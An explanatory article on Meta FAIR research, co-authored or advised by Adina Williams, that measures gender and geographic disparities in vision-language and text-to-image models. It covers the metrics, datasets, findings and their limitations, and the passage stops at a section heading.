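# Adina Williams and colleagues on geographic and gender disparities in image-generation and vision-language models

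## The researchers, and the 2023 study of gender disparities

A text-to-image model generates an image from a written prompt. A vision-language model learns from images and text together and relates the two. For example, it can pick the caption that fits a photograph or find the objects that a caption names. Developers train both kinds on large collections of captioned pictures, mostly from the internet, and both work better for some groups of people and some parts of the world than for others. Researchers call such a difference in measured performance a disparity. In 2023 and 2024, a group at FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory, published a series of papers on measuring disparities in generated pictures of everyday objects. The linguist Adina Williams co-authored the series.

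According to her undated Meta AI staff page, Adina Williams has been a research scientist in New York since October 2018 and previously earned a doctorate in linguistics at New York University, studying how the brain processes syntax and meaning. She gives the same job on her Bluesky profile, where the latest posts date from November 2025. Most of her publications listed in dblp, a computer science bibliography, concern language, including grammatical gender, inference between sentences and gender bias in dialogue systems. A smaller group concerns images.

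Five of those deal with image generation. In August 2023, *DIG In* (Hall, Ross and colleagues) proposed three automatic indicators of how generated objects compare with real photographs from different regions. In March 2024, *Improving Text-to-Image Consistency via Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Mañas, Astolfi and colleagues) had a language model repeatedly rewrite a user's prompt, feeding back a score for how well the resulting images matched the original prompt. In May, *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* compared automatic scores with the judgments of people in several regions. In June, *Decomposed evaluations of geographic disparities in text-to-image models* (Sureddy, Padalia and colleagues) scored objects and backgrounds separately. In December, *What makes a good metric?* (Ross, Hall and colleagues) examined four automatic measures of whether an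 image matches its prompt. Melissa Hall, Adriana Romero-Soriano and Williams co-wrote all five papers, and Candace Ross co-wrote four.

The gender study is older than any of these, and Williams did not write it. Melissa Hall, Laura Gustafson, Aaron Adcock, Ishan Misra and Candace Ross, all at Meta, wrote it and thank Williams and six other people for feedback. It is included here because two of them went on to write the geographic papers, which also score a model separately for each group and compare the results.

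### Embeddings, CLIP and zero-shot recognition

An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word, a sentence or an image. A network learns to assign the numbers so that related things receive similar lists. CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI introduced in 2021, contains two such networks, one for images and one for text. Training on matched pairs pulls the embedding of a photograph toward that of its own caption and away from the captions of other photographs. Afterwards anyone can compare any image x with any text t by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

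similarity(x, t) = f_image(x) · f_text(t) / (‖f_image(x)‖ ‖f_text(t)‖)

A higher value means that the text fits the image better, by CLIP's measure. CLIPScore, a common measure of whether a generated image shows what its prompt describes, is based on the same value.

An older image classifier has a fixed list of categories, and its developers must collect labelled examples for each one. CLIP needs only the category names. To see whether "necktie" or "umbrella" suits a picture better, a user computes a text embedding for each word and compares both with the picture's embedding. This is called zero-shot recognition, in which the model handles categories it was not specifically trained on. It also makes the model harder to check for fairness, because the list of possible categories has no limit. Other systems use CLIP as a component, so a weakness in CLIP can turn up in them too.

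An average over categories is a poor guide to such weaknesses. Suppose a model scores 80 on neckties and 60 on handbags in photographs of men, and the reverse in photographs of women. Its mean is 70 for both groups, and the model looks even-handed, though it is 20 points worse for one group or the other on every object in the test. (The numbers are invented, but this is the pattern that the Meta researchers went looking for.)

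### Three experiments on perceived gender

In January 2023, Hall, Gustafson and colleagues tested three models in *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities*. CLIP assigns labels to a whole image. Detic draws boxes around objects and names each box. LSeg gives a label to every pixel. Detic and LSeg both build on CLIP for their open vocabulary. To compare the three, the researchers reduced the boxes and pixel labels to whether the model had found a given object in the image.

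Most of the photographs came from Visual Genome, a collection of 108,000 images in which human annotators had drawn boxes around objects and people and labeled them. The researchers put an image in the women's group if it had a label such as "wife" or "bride", and in the men's group if it had one such as "son" or "groom". They dropped images that had terms for both, or only a neutral word such as "person". They also required an object to appear in at least 50 images of each group, which left 25,215 images and 408 objects. For a second test they used COCO, a dataset in which each image has five captions, and inferred perceived gender from caption words such as "he", "her" or "boys". Similar filtering left 1,412 images and 76 objects.

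In the first experiment, Hall and colleagues computed average precision (AP) separately for the men's images and the women's images and subtracted one from the other. AP measures how well a model ranks the images that contain an object above those that do not. For neckties, the images are sorted by the model's score for "necktie". At each image that really shows a necktie, the share of images so far that show one is calculated, and AP is the mean of those shares. If two images in five show a necktie, and the model ranks them first and third, AP is the mean of 1/1 and 2/3, or about 83 on a scale of 100.

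All three models showed large gaps for many objects, often in the same direction. For example, all three did better on neckties in images of men. Most of these gaps disappeared in the mean over all 408 objects. The researchers then matched objects between the two datasets and counted those with a gap of more than 5 points in the same direction in both datasets. They found 20 such objects for CLIP and 15 for Detic. COCO had only 76 objects, so the count for CLIP is at least a quarter of the objects that could be compared.

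The second experiment asked whether a model's confidence means the same thing for both groups. Take all the predictions that a model makes with about 70 percent confidence. If 70 percent of them are right, the model is well calibrated at that level. Expected calibration error measures how far a model departs from this, by sorting predictions into bins b according to confidence and averaging the distance between confidence and accuracy:

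ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

where n_b is the number of predictions in the bin and N the total. For many objects the error differed between images of men and images of women, in Detic and in LSeg alike. CLIP has no result here. The usual way to turn its similarities into probabilities forces them to add up to 1, which makes no sense when a photograph may show a necktie, a chair and a dog at once.

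In the third experiment, the researchers examined word2vec, an older language model that gives each word a single embedding, using a version trained on Google News. For each object, they measured how close its name was to a set of words for men and to a set of words for women. They added a modifier to ambiguous names, so that one sense of "knob" became "knob handle". The gender associations of the names tended to match the disparities in the vision models. For example, the models often recognised objects better in images of men when the objects' names were closer to the male words. Hall and colleagues concluded that social bias may be entering vision models through language.

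### How much the gaps can bear

Good evidence shows that models score differently on the two sets of photographs, but the cause is much less clear. In an appendix, Hall and colleagues report that Visual Genome's annotators used the label "necktie" both for the tie worn with a suit and for halter swimsuits, which tie at the neck and are worn mostly by women. A model that looks for ordinary neckties will therefore miss some "neckties" on women, and in those images, at least, the error is in the label. The researchers also found that hair and dresses differ in how prominently they appear in photographs of men and of women, and a prominent object is easier to recognise regardless of the person's gender.

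A more general problem is that AP depends on how common an object is. A model that ranks images at random earns an AP roughly equal to the share of images that contain the object. If neckties appear in 10 percent of the men's images and 1 percent of the women's, random ranking yields an AP of about 10 for men and 1 for women. This nine-point gap exceeds the threshold of 5, even though the ranking ignores what the images show. The minimum of 50 images per group guards against very small samples but does not equalise the shares.

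The same confound could produce some of the agreement between experiments. Neckties are presumably more common on men in COCO as well as in Visual Genome, so a gap caused by frequency would recur in the second dataset. Word2vec learns from which words appear near each other, and people write about neckties mostly in connection with men. Word2vec and the vision models would therefore be expected to match if both reflect who wears neckties, even if no bias passes from language to vision. The experiment compares the two sets of associations without intervening on either, so it can't separate these explanations. To do that, one could resample the photographs until each object is equally common in both groups, or use a ranking score that does not depend on frequency. Calibration has a related weakness, because the same visual evidence should produce less confidence in a group where the object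 is rarer.

There are also about twice as many images of men as of women. This does not by itself bias the result, but it makes the women's scores noisier, and with 1,412 images in all, some of the COCO scores are probably based on very few photographs. The 5-point threshold is a judgment about what size of gap matters in practice, not a statistical test, and some agreement between datasets would arise by chance.

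The gender labels are other people's impressions. Hall and colleagues acknowledge at length that nobody asked the people in the photographs their gender, that the two categories exclude anyone who fits neither, and that the method will misgender some people. An onlooker's impression is arguably the relevant variable for a study of how models respond to the way people look. The way the labels select images is harder to defend. A COCO photograph is included only if a caption-writer mentioned gender, and writers may do so more often for some people than for others. In *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, Ju, Ullrich and Williams (2024) found that gender was mentioned more often in two large bodies of text for occupations with a higher share of women. If caption-writers do the same, the selected photographs are a skewed sample.

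In *VISOGENDER*, Hall, Gonçalves Abrantes and colleagues (2023) argued that off-the-shelf datasets such as COCO were unsuitable for measuring bias because of their spurious correlations. The team, led by Siobhan Mackenzie Hall at Oxford, has no connection with the Meta paper. They collected 690 photographs of people at work in 23 occupations, balanced by perceived gender, and had models choose between captions such as "the doctor and his patient" and "the doctor and her patient". Balancing the photographs removed the frequency problem, but gaps in accuracy remained, and their direction and size depended on the model and the task.

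### Newer vision-language models

CLIP only scores how well a text fits an image. Most newer vision-language models write answers, so later studies tend to measure whether the model gets a person's gender right or assigns one without grounds. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises three large benchmarks from 2025, one with 34,581 questions about images, one with 171,000 images and one covering 22 AI assistants. All three point to widespread gender bias that varies with the model's design.

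Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, show how much gender gaps in error rates vary. They tested six models on gender-balanced sets and subtracted the error rate on images of women from the error rate on images of men. On the two-person photographs from VISOGENDER, the gap was −45 points for MiniCPM-o 2.6, which made far more errors on women, and +36 for Phi-3.5-vision. When the same six models wrote captions for COCO images, every gap was under two points, partly because the scoring counts a caption with no gendered word as correct. For three of the six models, the gap changed direction between COCO and another captioning dataset. Results from a single dataset are therefore weak evidence about a model's gender bias, and this applies equally to the 2023 study's COCO check.

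The gaps also change with the prompt. Xiang and colleagues put a few example images and answers before the question, a common way to show a model what kind of answer to give. With eight examples showing only women, MiniCPM's gap on the single-person photographs went from −27.5 to +27.2. The examples mainly raised errors on the gender they left out. They had no such effect when the model answered general questions about an image, which seldom have answers involving gender.

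In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji generated more than 800 images of faceless or obscured figures in 15 occupations and showed them to four models. Three of the models wrote "person" practically every time when asked to describe the scene, but all four heavily favored "male" when asked to guess male or female in one word. They labelled hairdressers male in 88 to 97 percent of images, though women hold 92 percent of those jobs in the United States, and babysitters male in 72 to 97 percent. Makeup artists were the only occupation that every model labelled mostly female. A guess about a faceless figure can't be wrong in the ordinary sense, so these percentages are not error rates like those above. But a model that followed employment statistics would have labelled the hairdressers female.

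Marin-Llobet and colleagues also compared the models' internal activations for each part of an image with the embeddings of male and female words. For some occupations, such as babysitting, the activations leaned female but the answer was male. The female lean was strongest in the middle layers and faded toward the output, whereas a male lean kept growing.

That finding bears on the old suggestion that bias comes in through language, which Zhao and colleagues tested more directly. They asked a model about one photograph twice, changing only the gender word in the question ("Is there a female nurse in the photo?"), then mixed one layer's activations from the first run into the second and recorded how much the answer changed. In most models the late language layers changed it most. In the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, on one dataset, the last of them accounted for 65 percent of the total effect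 and the vision layers for about 35 percent each. The test favored the language layers, because the researchers had changed a word and left the picture alone, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks. When they then intervened on six layers of that model to reduce its bias, the size of a layer's effect correlated only weakly with the improvement (0.33). Intervening on one language layer with a large effect barely reduced the bias, while intervening on the vision layers, where the effect had been small, reduced it a lot.

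## How the three geographic indicators work

The gender studies could count errors because annotators had already recorded what each photograph showed. A generated picture of a stove in West Asia has no correct answer to check it against. In *DIG In* (2023 preprint, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024), Hall and colleagues therefore compared whole sets of generated pictures with sets of real photographs from the same region.

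The calculation uses generated images, a reference dataset of real photographs and a feature extractor. The extractor is a network that converts each image into an embedding, here called its features.

### The photographs and the prompts

Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) describe *GeoDE*, a dataset of 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of object. They commissioned it from more than 4,500 paid workers in Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Europe, Southeast Asia and West Asia, at $1.08 an image. Each worker had to take new pictures in good light, with a single unobstructed object filling at least a quarter of the frame. Three or four countries supply most of the images in each region. These are Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa for Africa, and Argentina, Colombia and Mexico for the Americas, so "the Americas" in practice means Latin America.

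*The Dollar Street Dataset*, by Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues, describes 38,479 photographs from 404 homes in 63 countries, with monthly incomes from $26.99 to $19,671 per adult. Gapminder, a Swedish foundation, recruited photographers who spent up to a day in each home and covered as many as 289 topics, from toothbrushes to toilets. The photographs are spread very unevenly across countries, with 4,704 from India and 45 from Canada.

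Hall and colleagues kept only categories that name an object and occur in every region. From GeoDE they took 180 photographs of each of 27 objects in each of the six regions, 29,160 in all. Judging by the list in Sureddy and colleagues, the 27 include cars, stoves and dogs but not houses or religious buildings, which also look different from place to place. The numbers are equal because, if Africa had more photographs of stoves than Europe, a model's poor results on stoves would look like poor results on Africa. Hall, Mañas and colleagues (2024) point out in their paper on *EvalGIM*, a later software library from Meta, that the number of photographs also affects the scores directly.

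Dollar Street was too uneven to balance without losing most of its images, so Hall and colleagues kept 95 objects, with about 9,000 images from Asia, 3,500 each from Africa and the Americas, and 2,700 from Europe. They removed photographs with more than one object label. This can exclude relevant photographs, such as a picture of a hand labeled both "hand palm" and "toothbrush" because people in that home clean their teeth with their fingers.

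The prompts come in three forms: {object}, {object} in {region} and {object} in {country}, for example "car", "car in Africa" and "car in Nigeria". Hall and colleagues generated as many images as there were real photographs for comparison. For GeoDE, they split the country prompts evenly among three countries per region, then pooled the results by region. With the prompt "car", the same kind of output is compared with each region's photographs, so any gap between regions comes from the photographs and the scores show which regions' cars the model's default output most resembles.

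Hall and colleagues acknowledge that a region prompt is a slightly strange request. People tend to mention what is unusual. For example, where bananas are usually yellow, people mention a banana's color more often when it is green. Someone in Lagos who wants a picture of a car has little reason to add "in Africa", so adding those words may lead the model to include scenery that the person would not expect.

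### Precision and coverage

Comparing images pixel by pixel would be useless, because shifting a picture sideways by one pixel changes almost every value. Hall and colleagues instead used the features of Inception v3, an image classifier that researchers have long used for this purpose. Call the features of the real images r_1, …, r_N and those of the generated images g_1, …, g_M. Around each real image r_j, draw a sphere S_j whose radius is the distance from r_j to its k-th nearest neighbor among the other real images. The spheres are small where real photographs crowd together and large where they are sparse. Then

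precision = (number of g_i that lie in at least one sphere S_j) / M

coverage = (number of spheres S_j that contain at least one g_i) / N

Precision measures realism as the share of generated images that fall close to real ones. Coverage measures diversity as the share of real images that have a generated image close by.

Suppose the features are single numbers on a line, k is 1, and the real images lie at 0, 1, 5 and 6. Each real image's nearest neighbor is at distance 1, so every sphere has radius 1. The generated images lie at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 9. The first three fall inside the spheres around 0 and 1, and the fourth falls outside every sphere, so precision is 3/4. The spheres around 5 and 6 contain no generated images, so coverage is 2/4. The model's output is mostly realistic but misses half of the real variety. For example, a model might generate convincing jeeps but no sedans.

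Tuomas Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, who introduced this form of precision in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019), report that a larger k raises the score. Sureddy and colleagues and *EvalGIM* both use k = 3.

With k = 3, even a perfect model would not be expected to reach 100 percent coverage. If real and generated images come from the same distribution in equal numbers, each of the k images nearest to a real photograph, whether real or generated, has about an even chance of being real. The photograph's sphere contains no generated images only if all k are real, which has a probability of about 1/2^k. Expected coverage is therefore about 1 − 1/2^k, or 87.5 percent for k = 3. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) introduced coverage and derived this result in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*. They preferred k = 5, which gives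 about 97 percent.

Coverage also ignores proportions. A sphere with one generated image counts as much as a sphere with fifty, so a model that draws rusty cars nine times in ten can still raise its coverage with an occasional new one. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) expresses both scores as the extreme points of curves, so reporting only those two numbers omits the rest of each curve.

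### The alternatives

The usual score for image generators is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It summarizes each set of features by its mean and covariance, treats both sets as normal distributions, and computes the distance between them. The resulting single number doesn't distinguish poor realism from poor diversity. In *EvalGIM*, for example, one newer model ranked last on FID and first on precision.

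Recall, which is usually paired with precision, reverses the roles by drawing spheres around the generated images and counting the real images inside them. In the example above, the stray image at 9 has its nearest generated neighbor at 0.6, so its sphere has a radius of 8.4 and contains the real images at 1, 5 and 6. Recall is therefore 3/4. Without the stray image it would be zero, because the other three spheres have a radius of only 0.1. A single bad image can thus make a model look diverse when measured by recall, whereas coverage is 2/4 with or without it. When Naeem and colleagues added the oddest outputs of an image generator to the rest, recall rose by more than 11 percent for faces and 15 percent for bedrooms, and coverage rose by less than 2 percent.

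The case against density is weaker. Density counts how many real spheres contain each generated image and divides the average by k. In the example, three images lie in two spheres each, so density is 6/4, or 1.5. Hall and colleagues rejected it because regions with wider economic differences may have more varied cars and houses, and density is higher when generated images land where real photographs are close together. But Naeem and colleagues proved that a perfect model has an expected density of 1 whatever the distribution. Precision has no such guarantee, and in one of their tests with identical distributions it was 0.68. It also changed with the type of data, so a perfect model could have lower precision for Africa than for Europe because the photographs are spread out differently. Scoring one half of each region's real photographs against the other half would show how large this effect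 is.

Unusual real photographs can also inflate precision, because their spheres are large. When Sureddy and colleagues scored backgrounds alone, precision for Africa was high and coverage was low. They suspected the cause was a few real photographs with sandy, empty backgrounds, each of which had more than 50 generated images in its sphere. Density would have given those generated images less credit, but *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) found density unreliable for large samples, where it tends toward 1.

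### From scores to indicators

The Region Indicator measures precision and coverage for all objects in a region taken together. For GeoDE, Hall and colleagues compared 4,860 real photographs from Africa with 4,860 images generated for Africa, and did the same for the other five regions. They also computed the indicator for Dollar Street's four regions. Because the calculation pools all objects, it doesn't require a generated bag to resemble a real bag, so a picture of the wrong object can still count as realistic.

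The Object-Region Indicator closes that loophole by computing the same two scores separately for each object in each region, such as stoves in West Asia. GeoDE has 162 such combinations, each with 180 real photographs. Hall and colleagues did not compute this indicator for Dollar Street because many of its combinations have too few images.

Neither indicator directly checks whether the picture shows what the prompt named. The Object Consistency Indicator does this with CLIPScore and needs no reference photographs. *CLIPScore* (2021), by Jack Hessel and colleagues, introduced the score for judging captions written for existing images. The original formula, as *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) sets it out, is

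CLIPScore(x, t) = 2.5 · max(similarity(x, t), 0)

where similarity is the cosine measure from the previous section. Hall and colleagues used the plain cosine without the factor of 2.5, so their values are not comparable with scores on the original scale.

For an image generated from "bag in Africa", the text t is only "bag". Hall and colleagues left out the region to limit the influence of CLIP's own associations with places, since a score for the full prompt could favor an image that looks stereotypically African. A landscape with no bag should score low, however African it looks. But this means the indicator can't detect a model that draws the same bag for every region. *EvalGIM* later used the full prompt, with a warning that CLIPScore may favor stereotypes.

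Hall and colleagues then took the 10th percentile of the scores for each object, the value below which the lowest tenth fall, and averaged it over objects. They chose the low end after looking at the distributions and finding that it was the most informative about missing objects. If 15 of 100 pictures lack the bag, the mean may change little, but the 10th percentile will probably be among the scores of those 15. If only five lack it, the 10th percentile can also fail to reflect them.

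### Where the measurements can go wrong

Precision and coverage depend on who took the reference photographs and under what instructions. GeoDE at first received too few pictures of stoves, so the organizers told workers that a stove meant any electric, gas or induction cooking surface. A generated image of a charcoal stove will therefore have few neighbors in GeoDE, even if people in the region cook on charcoal. The scores also depend on photographic style. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a simple classifier that distinguished GeoDE from a collection of web photographs with 96.3 percent accuracy, though different mixes of regions may explain some of that. Image generators learn largely from web pictures, so their distance from GeoDE probably reflects style as well as geography. This would lower scores in every region but affects comparisons between regions less.

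Hall and colleagues responded by using two independently collected datasets and interpreting each result in light of how its photographs were chosen. Dollar Street's focus on poor and remote homes changes one of their results for Africa. Comparing two datasets can reveal such a dependence, but it can't show which set of photographs is closer to ordinary life. Dataset size is also a problem, because a small dataset gives a poor estimate of where real images lie, and a large one may contain more variety than any model can cover. They offered no correction for this and only advised choosing the reference data carefully.

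Inception v3 was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs mostly from North America and Western Europe, and it responds more to texture than to shape. It may therefore distinguish between types of Western stove better than between types that were rare in its training data. This could raise or lower the scores, because the same features determine both the distances and the radii of the spheres. Hall and colleagues kept Inception v3 because it was standard. They suggested DINOv2, a newer network trained on more data, but noted that its biases were less well known. They also called for comparing extractors with human judgments.

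CLIP treats some versions of an object as more typical than others. For example, Hall and colleagues note that it may rate a large stove with an oven as more stove-like than a camp stove. Leaving the region out of the text doesn't correct this. The concern is realistic, since Ramaswamy and colleagues found that CLIP recognized 95 percent of GeoDE's stoves from the Americas but only 67 percent of those from East Asia. Recognition also depends on which other labels are available, so these figures don't translate directly into CLIPScores, but an accurate picture of an East Asian stove could well score lower than a picture of one from the Americas.

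None of the three indicators captures differences within a region. Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa share one score, even when the prompt names the country, and a model that draws only wealthy households may get the same score as one that draws only poor households. Hall and colleagues recommended that people also inspect the images, and printed samples of real and generated pictures beside their scores.

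## What the indicators found

Hall and colleagues generated images with five models in May and June 2023. *DIG In* gives most of them descriptive labels that match known systems. "LDM 1.5 (Open)" and "LDM 2.1 (Open)" correspond to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, which anyone can download. An LDM, or latent diffusion model, starts from random noise in a compressed form of the image and removes the noise step by step. "LDM 2.1 (Closed)" is a similar model offered through a paid service for artists. "DM w/ CLIP Latents", also paid, corresponds to OpenAI's DALL·E 2. The fifth is GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI model whose training data excluded people and violent objects. Most of the scores appear only in charts, so the results mainly show which scores were higher or lower.

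### Adding a place to the prompt

When the prompt named only an object, such as "car", each model's precision and coverage were similar across regions, meaning its pictures resembled each region's photographs about equally. Scores for individual objects did vary by region, sometimes because of the photographs. For example, dogs had lower coverage in West Asia, where GeoDE has more photographs of dogs lying near grass, taken from above.

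When prompts named a region, images for Africa, West Asia and East Asia had lower precision and coverage than those for Europe and the Americas. Every model except DM w/ CLIP Latents also scored lower with a region in the prompt than without one. The prompt "car in Africa" produced almost nothing but boxy SUVs in rural or desert settings, which are rare in GeoDE. For "stove in West Asia", DM w/ CLIP Latents generated round basins of burning coal, and LDM 1.5 (Open) generated stoves with ovens standing outdoors. The coal basins are weaker evidence than the cars because GeoDE's definition of a stove excluded coal and charcoal.

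Naming a country instead of a region raised coverage in most regions for every model except GLIDE, usually with little loss of precision. Cars in African countries now included sedans, and LDM 1.5 (Open) drew freestanding gas and electric stoves for countries in West Asia. Some of the gain in coverage probably comes from pooling three countries per region, since three narrow sets of pictures usually cover more than one does. But pooling doesn't explain why single prompts produced more ordinary stoves. The models seem to have learned more specific information than region prompts bring out. *AI's Blind Spots* (2025) similarly reports that open diffusion models distinguished between places within the United States but drew narrow stereotypes of the country as a whole.

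Consistency measures whether the named object appears at all. It fell for every model when the prompt named a region, but Africa did not always score lowest. DM w/ CLIP Latents scored highest for Europe and lowest for Africa, while LDM 2.1 (Closed) scored lowest for Europe and highest for the Americas. LDM 2.1 (Closed) often left the object out and produced only scenery. Prompts that named a country could cause the same problem, and many of the low-scoring pictures of bags showed the country's flag.

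### Why Dollar Street reversed the result for Africa

Adding the region to the prompt improved Africa's scores when Dollar Street was the reference dataset. Hall and colleagues attribute this to Dollar Street's photographs, which probably show more low-income settings and more background because the dataset concentrates on poor and remote homes and sets no minimum size for the object. The generated images also show low-income settings and visible background.

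The models' pictures of Africa resemble some real places there, but they leave out most of what GeoDE's contributors photographed in Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. In the GeoDE result, "less realistic" therefore means less like that particular collection of photographs. The criticism about stereotypes still holds despite the reversal, because a stereotype can be accurate for some households and still represent a continent poorly. The size of the gap between regions is much less certain.

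### Objects and backgrounds

A low score for a whole image could come from the object, such as a car, or from the background, such as a desert. Sureddy and colleagues scored the two separately with a method they call Decomposed-DIG. One network drew a box around the named object, and another traced its outline. The researchers then extracted features with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of small patches. They blocked its attention to patches without any object pixels when scoring objects, and to the object patches when scoring backgrounds. They dropped three of GeoDE's 27 objects because the outlines were often wrong.

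They applied this to LDM 1.5 with region prompts. Average precision across regions was 0.617 for objects and 0.481 for backgrounds, so the objects looked more realistic than their surroundings. Average coverage was almost the same for both, at 0.377 for objects and 0.383 for backgrounds, but background coverage varied far more between regions. It was twice as high in Southeast Asia, the best region, as in Africa, the worst. For objects, the best region's coverage was only 1.2 times the worst region's.

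The backgrounds generated for Africa rarely included paved streets, plain concrete or buildings. The researchers looked through all the cars generated for Africa and found no red sedans, and more than 90 percent of the cars were dirty and rusty. The images generated for Europe also had oddities, such as cooking pots standing outside on stone or against brick walls.

Comparing objects with backgrounds assumes that the feature extractor handles both equally well, and Sureddy and colleagues acknowledge that it may not. The extractor was trained to classify images, most of them unmasked. Also, when the software found no object in an image, the whole image counted as background. Neither problem obviously favors one region, so the difference between regions is more reliable than the difference between objects and backgrounds.

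### "Car in Europe" and "European car"

Because backgrounds varied most, Sureddy and colleagues tried wording that emphasized the setting less. They replaced "car in Europe" with "European car" and made the same change for the other objects and regions.

| Measure for LDM 1.5 | "car in Europe" | "European car" |
|---|---|---|
| Background coverage, worst region | 0.278 | 0.423 |
| Background coverage, average | 0.383 | 0.461 |
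| Background precision, average | 0.481 | 0.466 |
| Object coverage, worst region | 0.352 | 0.344 |
| Object precision, average | 0.617 | 0.665 |

The change raised the worst region's background coverage by 52 percent, a good result given that it requires no retraining. Average background precision fell by 3 percent and the worst region's object coverage fell by 2 percent, but both drops are small enough to be noise in a test of one model.

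People tend to mention mainly what is unusual, which linguists call markedness, and this may explain part of the improvement. The tendency affects training captions as well as prompts. A caption with the words "in Africa" is more likely to belong to a travel or stock photograph, in which the place is part of the subject. A model trained on such captions would learn to associate "in Africa" with scenery. Hall and colleagues suggested this possibility but did not test it.

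Markedness can't be the whole explanation, because "European car" mentions geography too. The grammar also matters. "In Europe" specifies where the car is, while "European" specifies what kind of car it is, and a European car can be parked anywhere. The new wording may therefore work partly because it no longer requires the image to be set in Europe. It would not help a user who wants to see a street in Europe.

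In a small experiment on cars and stoves, Hall and colleagues found that prompting the two open LDMs in Arabic, Hausa or Zulu did not help. The pictures often failed to match the prompt and remained stereotyped, which is unsurprising for models trained largely on English captions.

### Did better images cost geographic representation?

*DIG In* claims that progress in image quality came at the expense of geographic representation. This claim rests mainly on LDM 1.5 (Open) outscoring the two newer 2.1 models. Hall and colleagues suspected that the cause was extra rounds of training on attractive pictures, which could move a model away from ordinary photographs. But LDM 1.5 had also been through aesthetic fine-tuning, and the versions differed in other ways. The initial training set for 2.1 had about 5 billion images instead of 2 billion and excluded explicit material. Scores also didn't consistently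 fall from older models to newer ones. GLIDE was older than any of the LDMs and had poor diversity and consistency, while the newer DM w/ CLIP Latents did well on realism and consistency.

A larger comparison from the same laboratory gives the claim more support. In *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models*, Astolfi, Careil and colleagues (2024) tested LDM 1.5, 2.1, XL and XL-Turbo on GeoDE. They also varied the generation settings, including guidance, in which a model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, then exaggerates the difference. For each region, they looked for combinations of model and settings that no other combination beat on both of two measures. LDM 1.5 was in at least one such combination in every region. The newer models had smaller regional gaps in consistency but larger ones in realism, and less diversity everywhere.

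This makes it unlikely that the 2023 result came from one unlucky choice of settings. It also complicates the idea of a trade-off. On COCO, the newer models gained realism and consistency as they lost diversity. On GeoDE, the oldest model tended to do better on all three, so the improvement did not extend to pictures of ordinary objects around the world. However, all four models belong to one family.

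The most extensive recent test is by Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDiv*. They generated 160,000 images of ten subjects in 16 countries, using Stable Diffusion 2.1, 3 Medium and 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, a model from Black Forest Labs. They used no reference photographs. Language models wrote multiple-choice questions, such as what a house is made of or what kind of road is visible, and a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered them for each picture. The diversity score for a question is

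diversity = (exp(H) − 1) / (A − 1)

where A is the number of possible answers and H is the entropy of the answers given, a measure of how evenly they are spread. If every picture gets the same answer, the score is 0, and if all answers are equally common, it is 1. With two possible answers and a 90–10 split, it is 0.38. Gemini also rated each picture from 1 to 5 for affluence and for how well maintained the subject looked, and the researchers computed the diversity of those ratings in the same way.

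To check the method, the researchers compared Gemini's answers to 240 questions with the majority answer of three people, and 86 percent matched. For the ratings, they recruited people from the countries shown. The rank correlation between these people's ratings and Gemini's was 0.76 for affluence and 0.69 for maintenance, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They found no participants for Nigeria or Turkey. This matters for Nigeria because the models portrayed it as one of the three poorest countries, along with India and Colombia.

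| Model | Diversity of the subject's appearance | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.51 | 0.425 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.45 | 0.366 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.42 | 0.315 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.40 | 0.346 |

The rows are in order of release, and diversity of appearance falls with each release. Real GeoDE photographs scored 0.60. The overall score, which averages appearance, background, affluence and maintenance, exaggerates how far FLUX.1 lags behind. FLUX.1 makes nearly everything look new, so its diversity score for maintenance is only 0.15. If it had matched the other three models' average of about 0.40 for maintenance, it would have ranked second overall.

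These scores measure variety, not accuracy. Japan, Britain and the United States were among the least diverse countries, along with India. This doesn't contradict *DIG In*, because coverage measures how much of the real variety a model reproduces, whereas a country whose houses are mostly brick should score low in GeoDiv. An older model can also gain variety from its mistakes. Stable Diffusion 2.1 put 84 percent of its stoves and 99 percent of its chairs outdoors. The newer FLUX.1 was much closer to the GeoDE photographs on this point, with 12 percent of stoves and 16 percent of chairs outdoors, compared with 7 and 12 percent in the photographs.

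Stereotyped backgrounds remained common, though. Across the four models, 77 percent of images of cars in Nigeria had a dirt or gravel road in the background, while 85 percent of images of cars in the United States had a paved one.

Results for OpenAI's models are more mixed. Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026), in *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, asked each model 30 times for an image of Vienna and recorded the main landmark. GPT Image 1 drew St. Stephen's Cathedral 97 percent of the time. DALL·E 2, the oldest model, had the most even spread of landmarks, although the researchers could identify one in only 67 percent of its images. DALL·E 3 was the second least diverse. The newest model, GPT Image 1.5, was the most diverse when the researchers counted two churches as more alike than a church and an opera house and gave more weight to common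 landmarks. The study shows that an older model can be more diverse, but one city and 30 images per model are not enough to establish a steady decline.

Successive Stable Diffusion models have produced less varied pictures of everyday objects, but some kinds of realism have improved, and the pattern doesn't clearly extend to other companies' models. This evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in *DIG In*.

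### Training data and other causes

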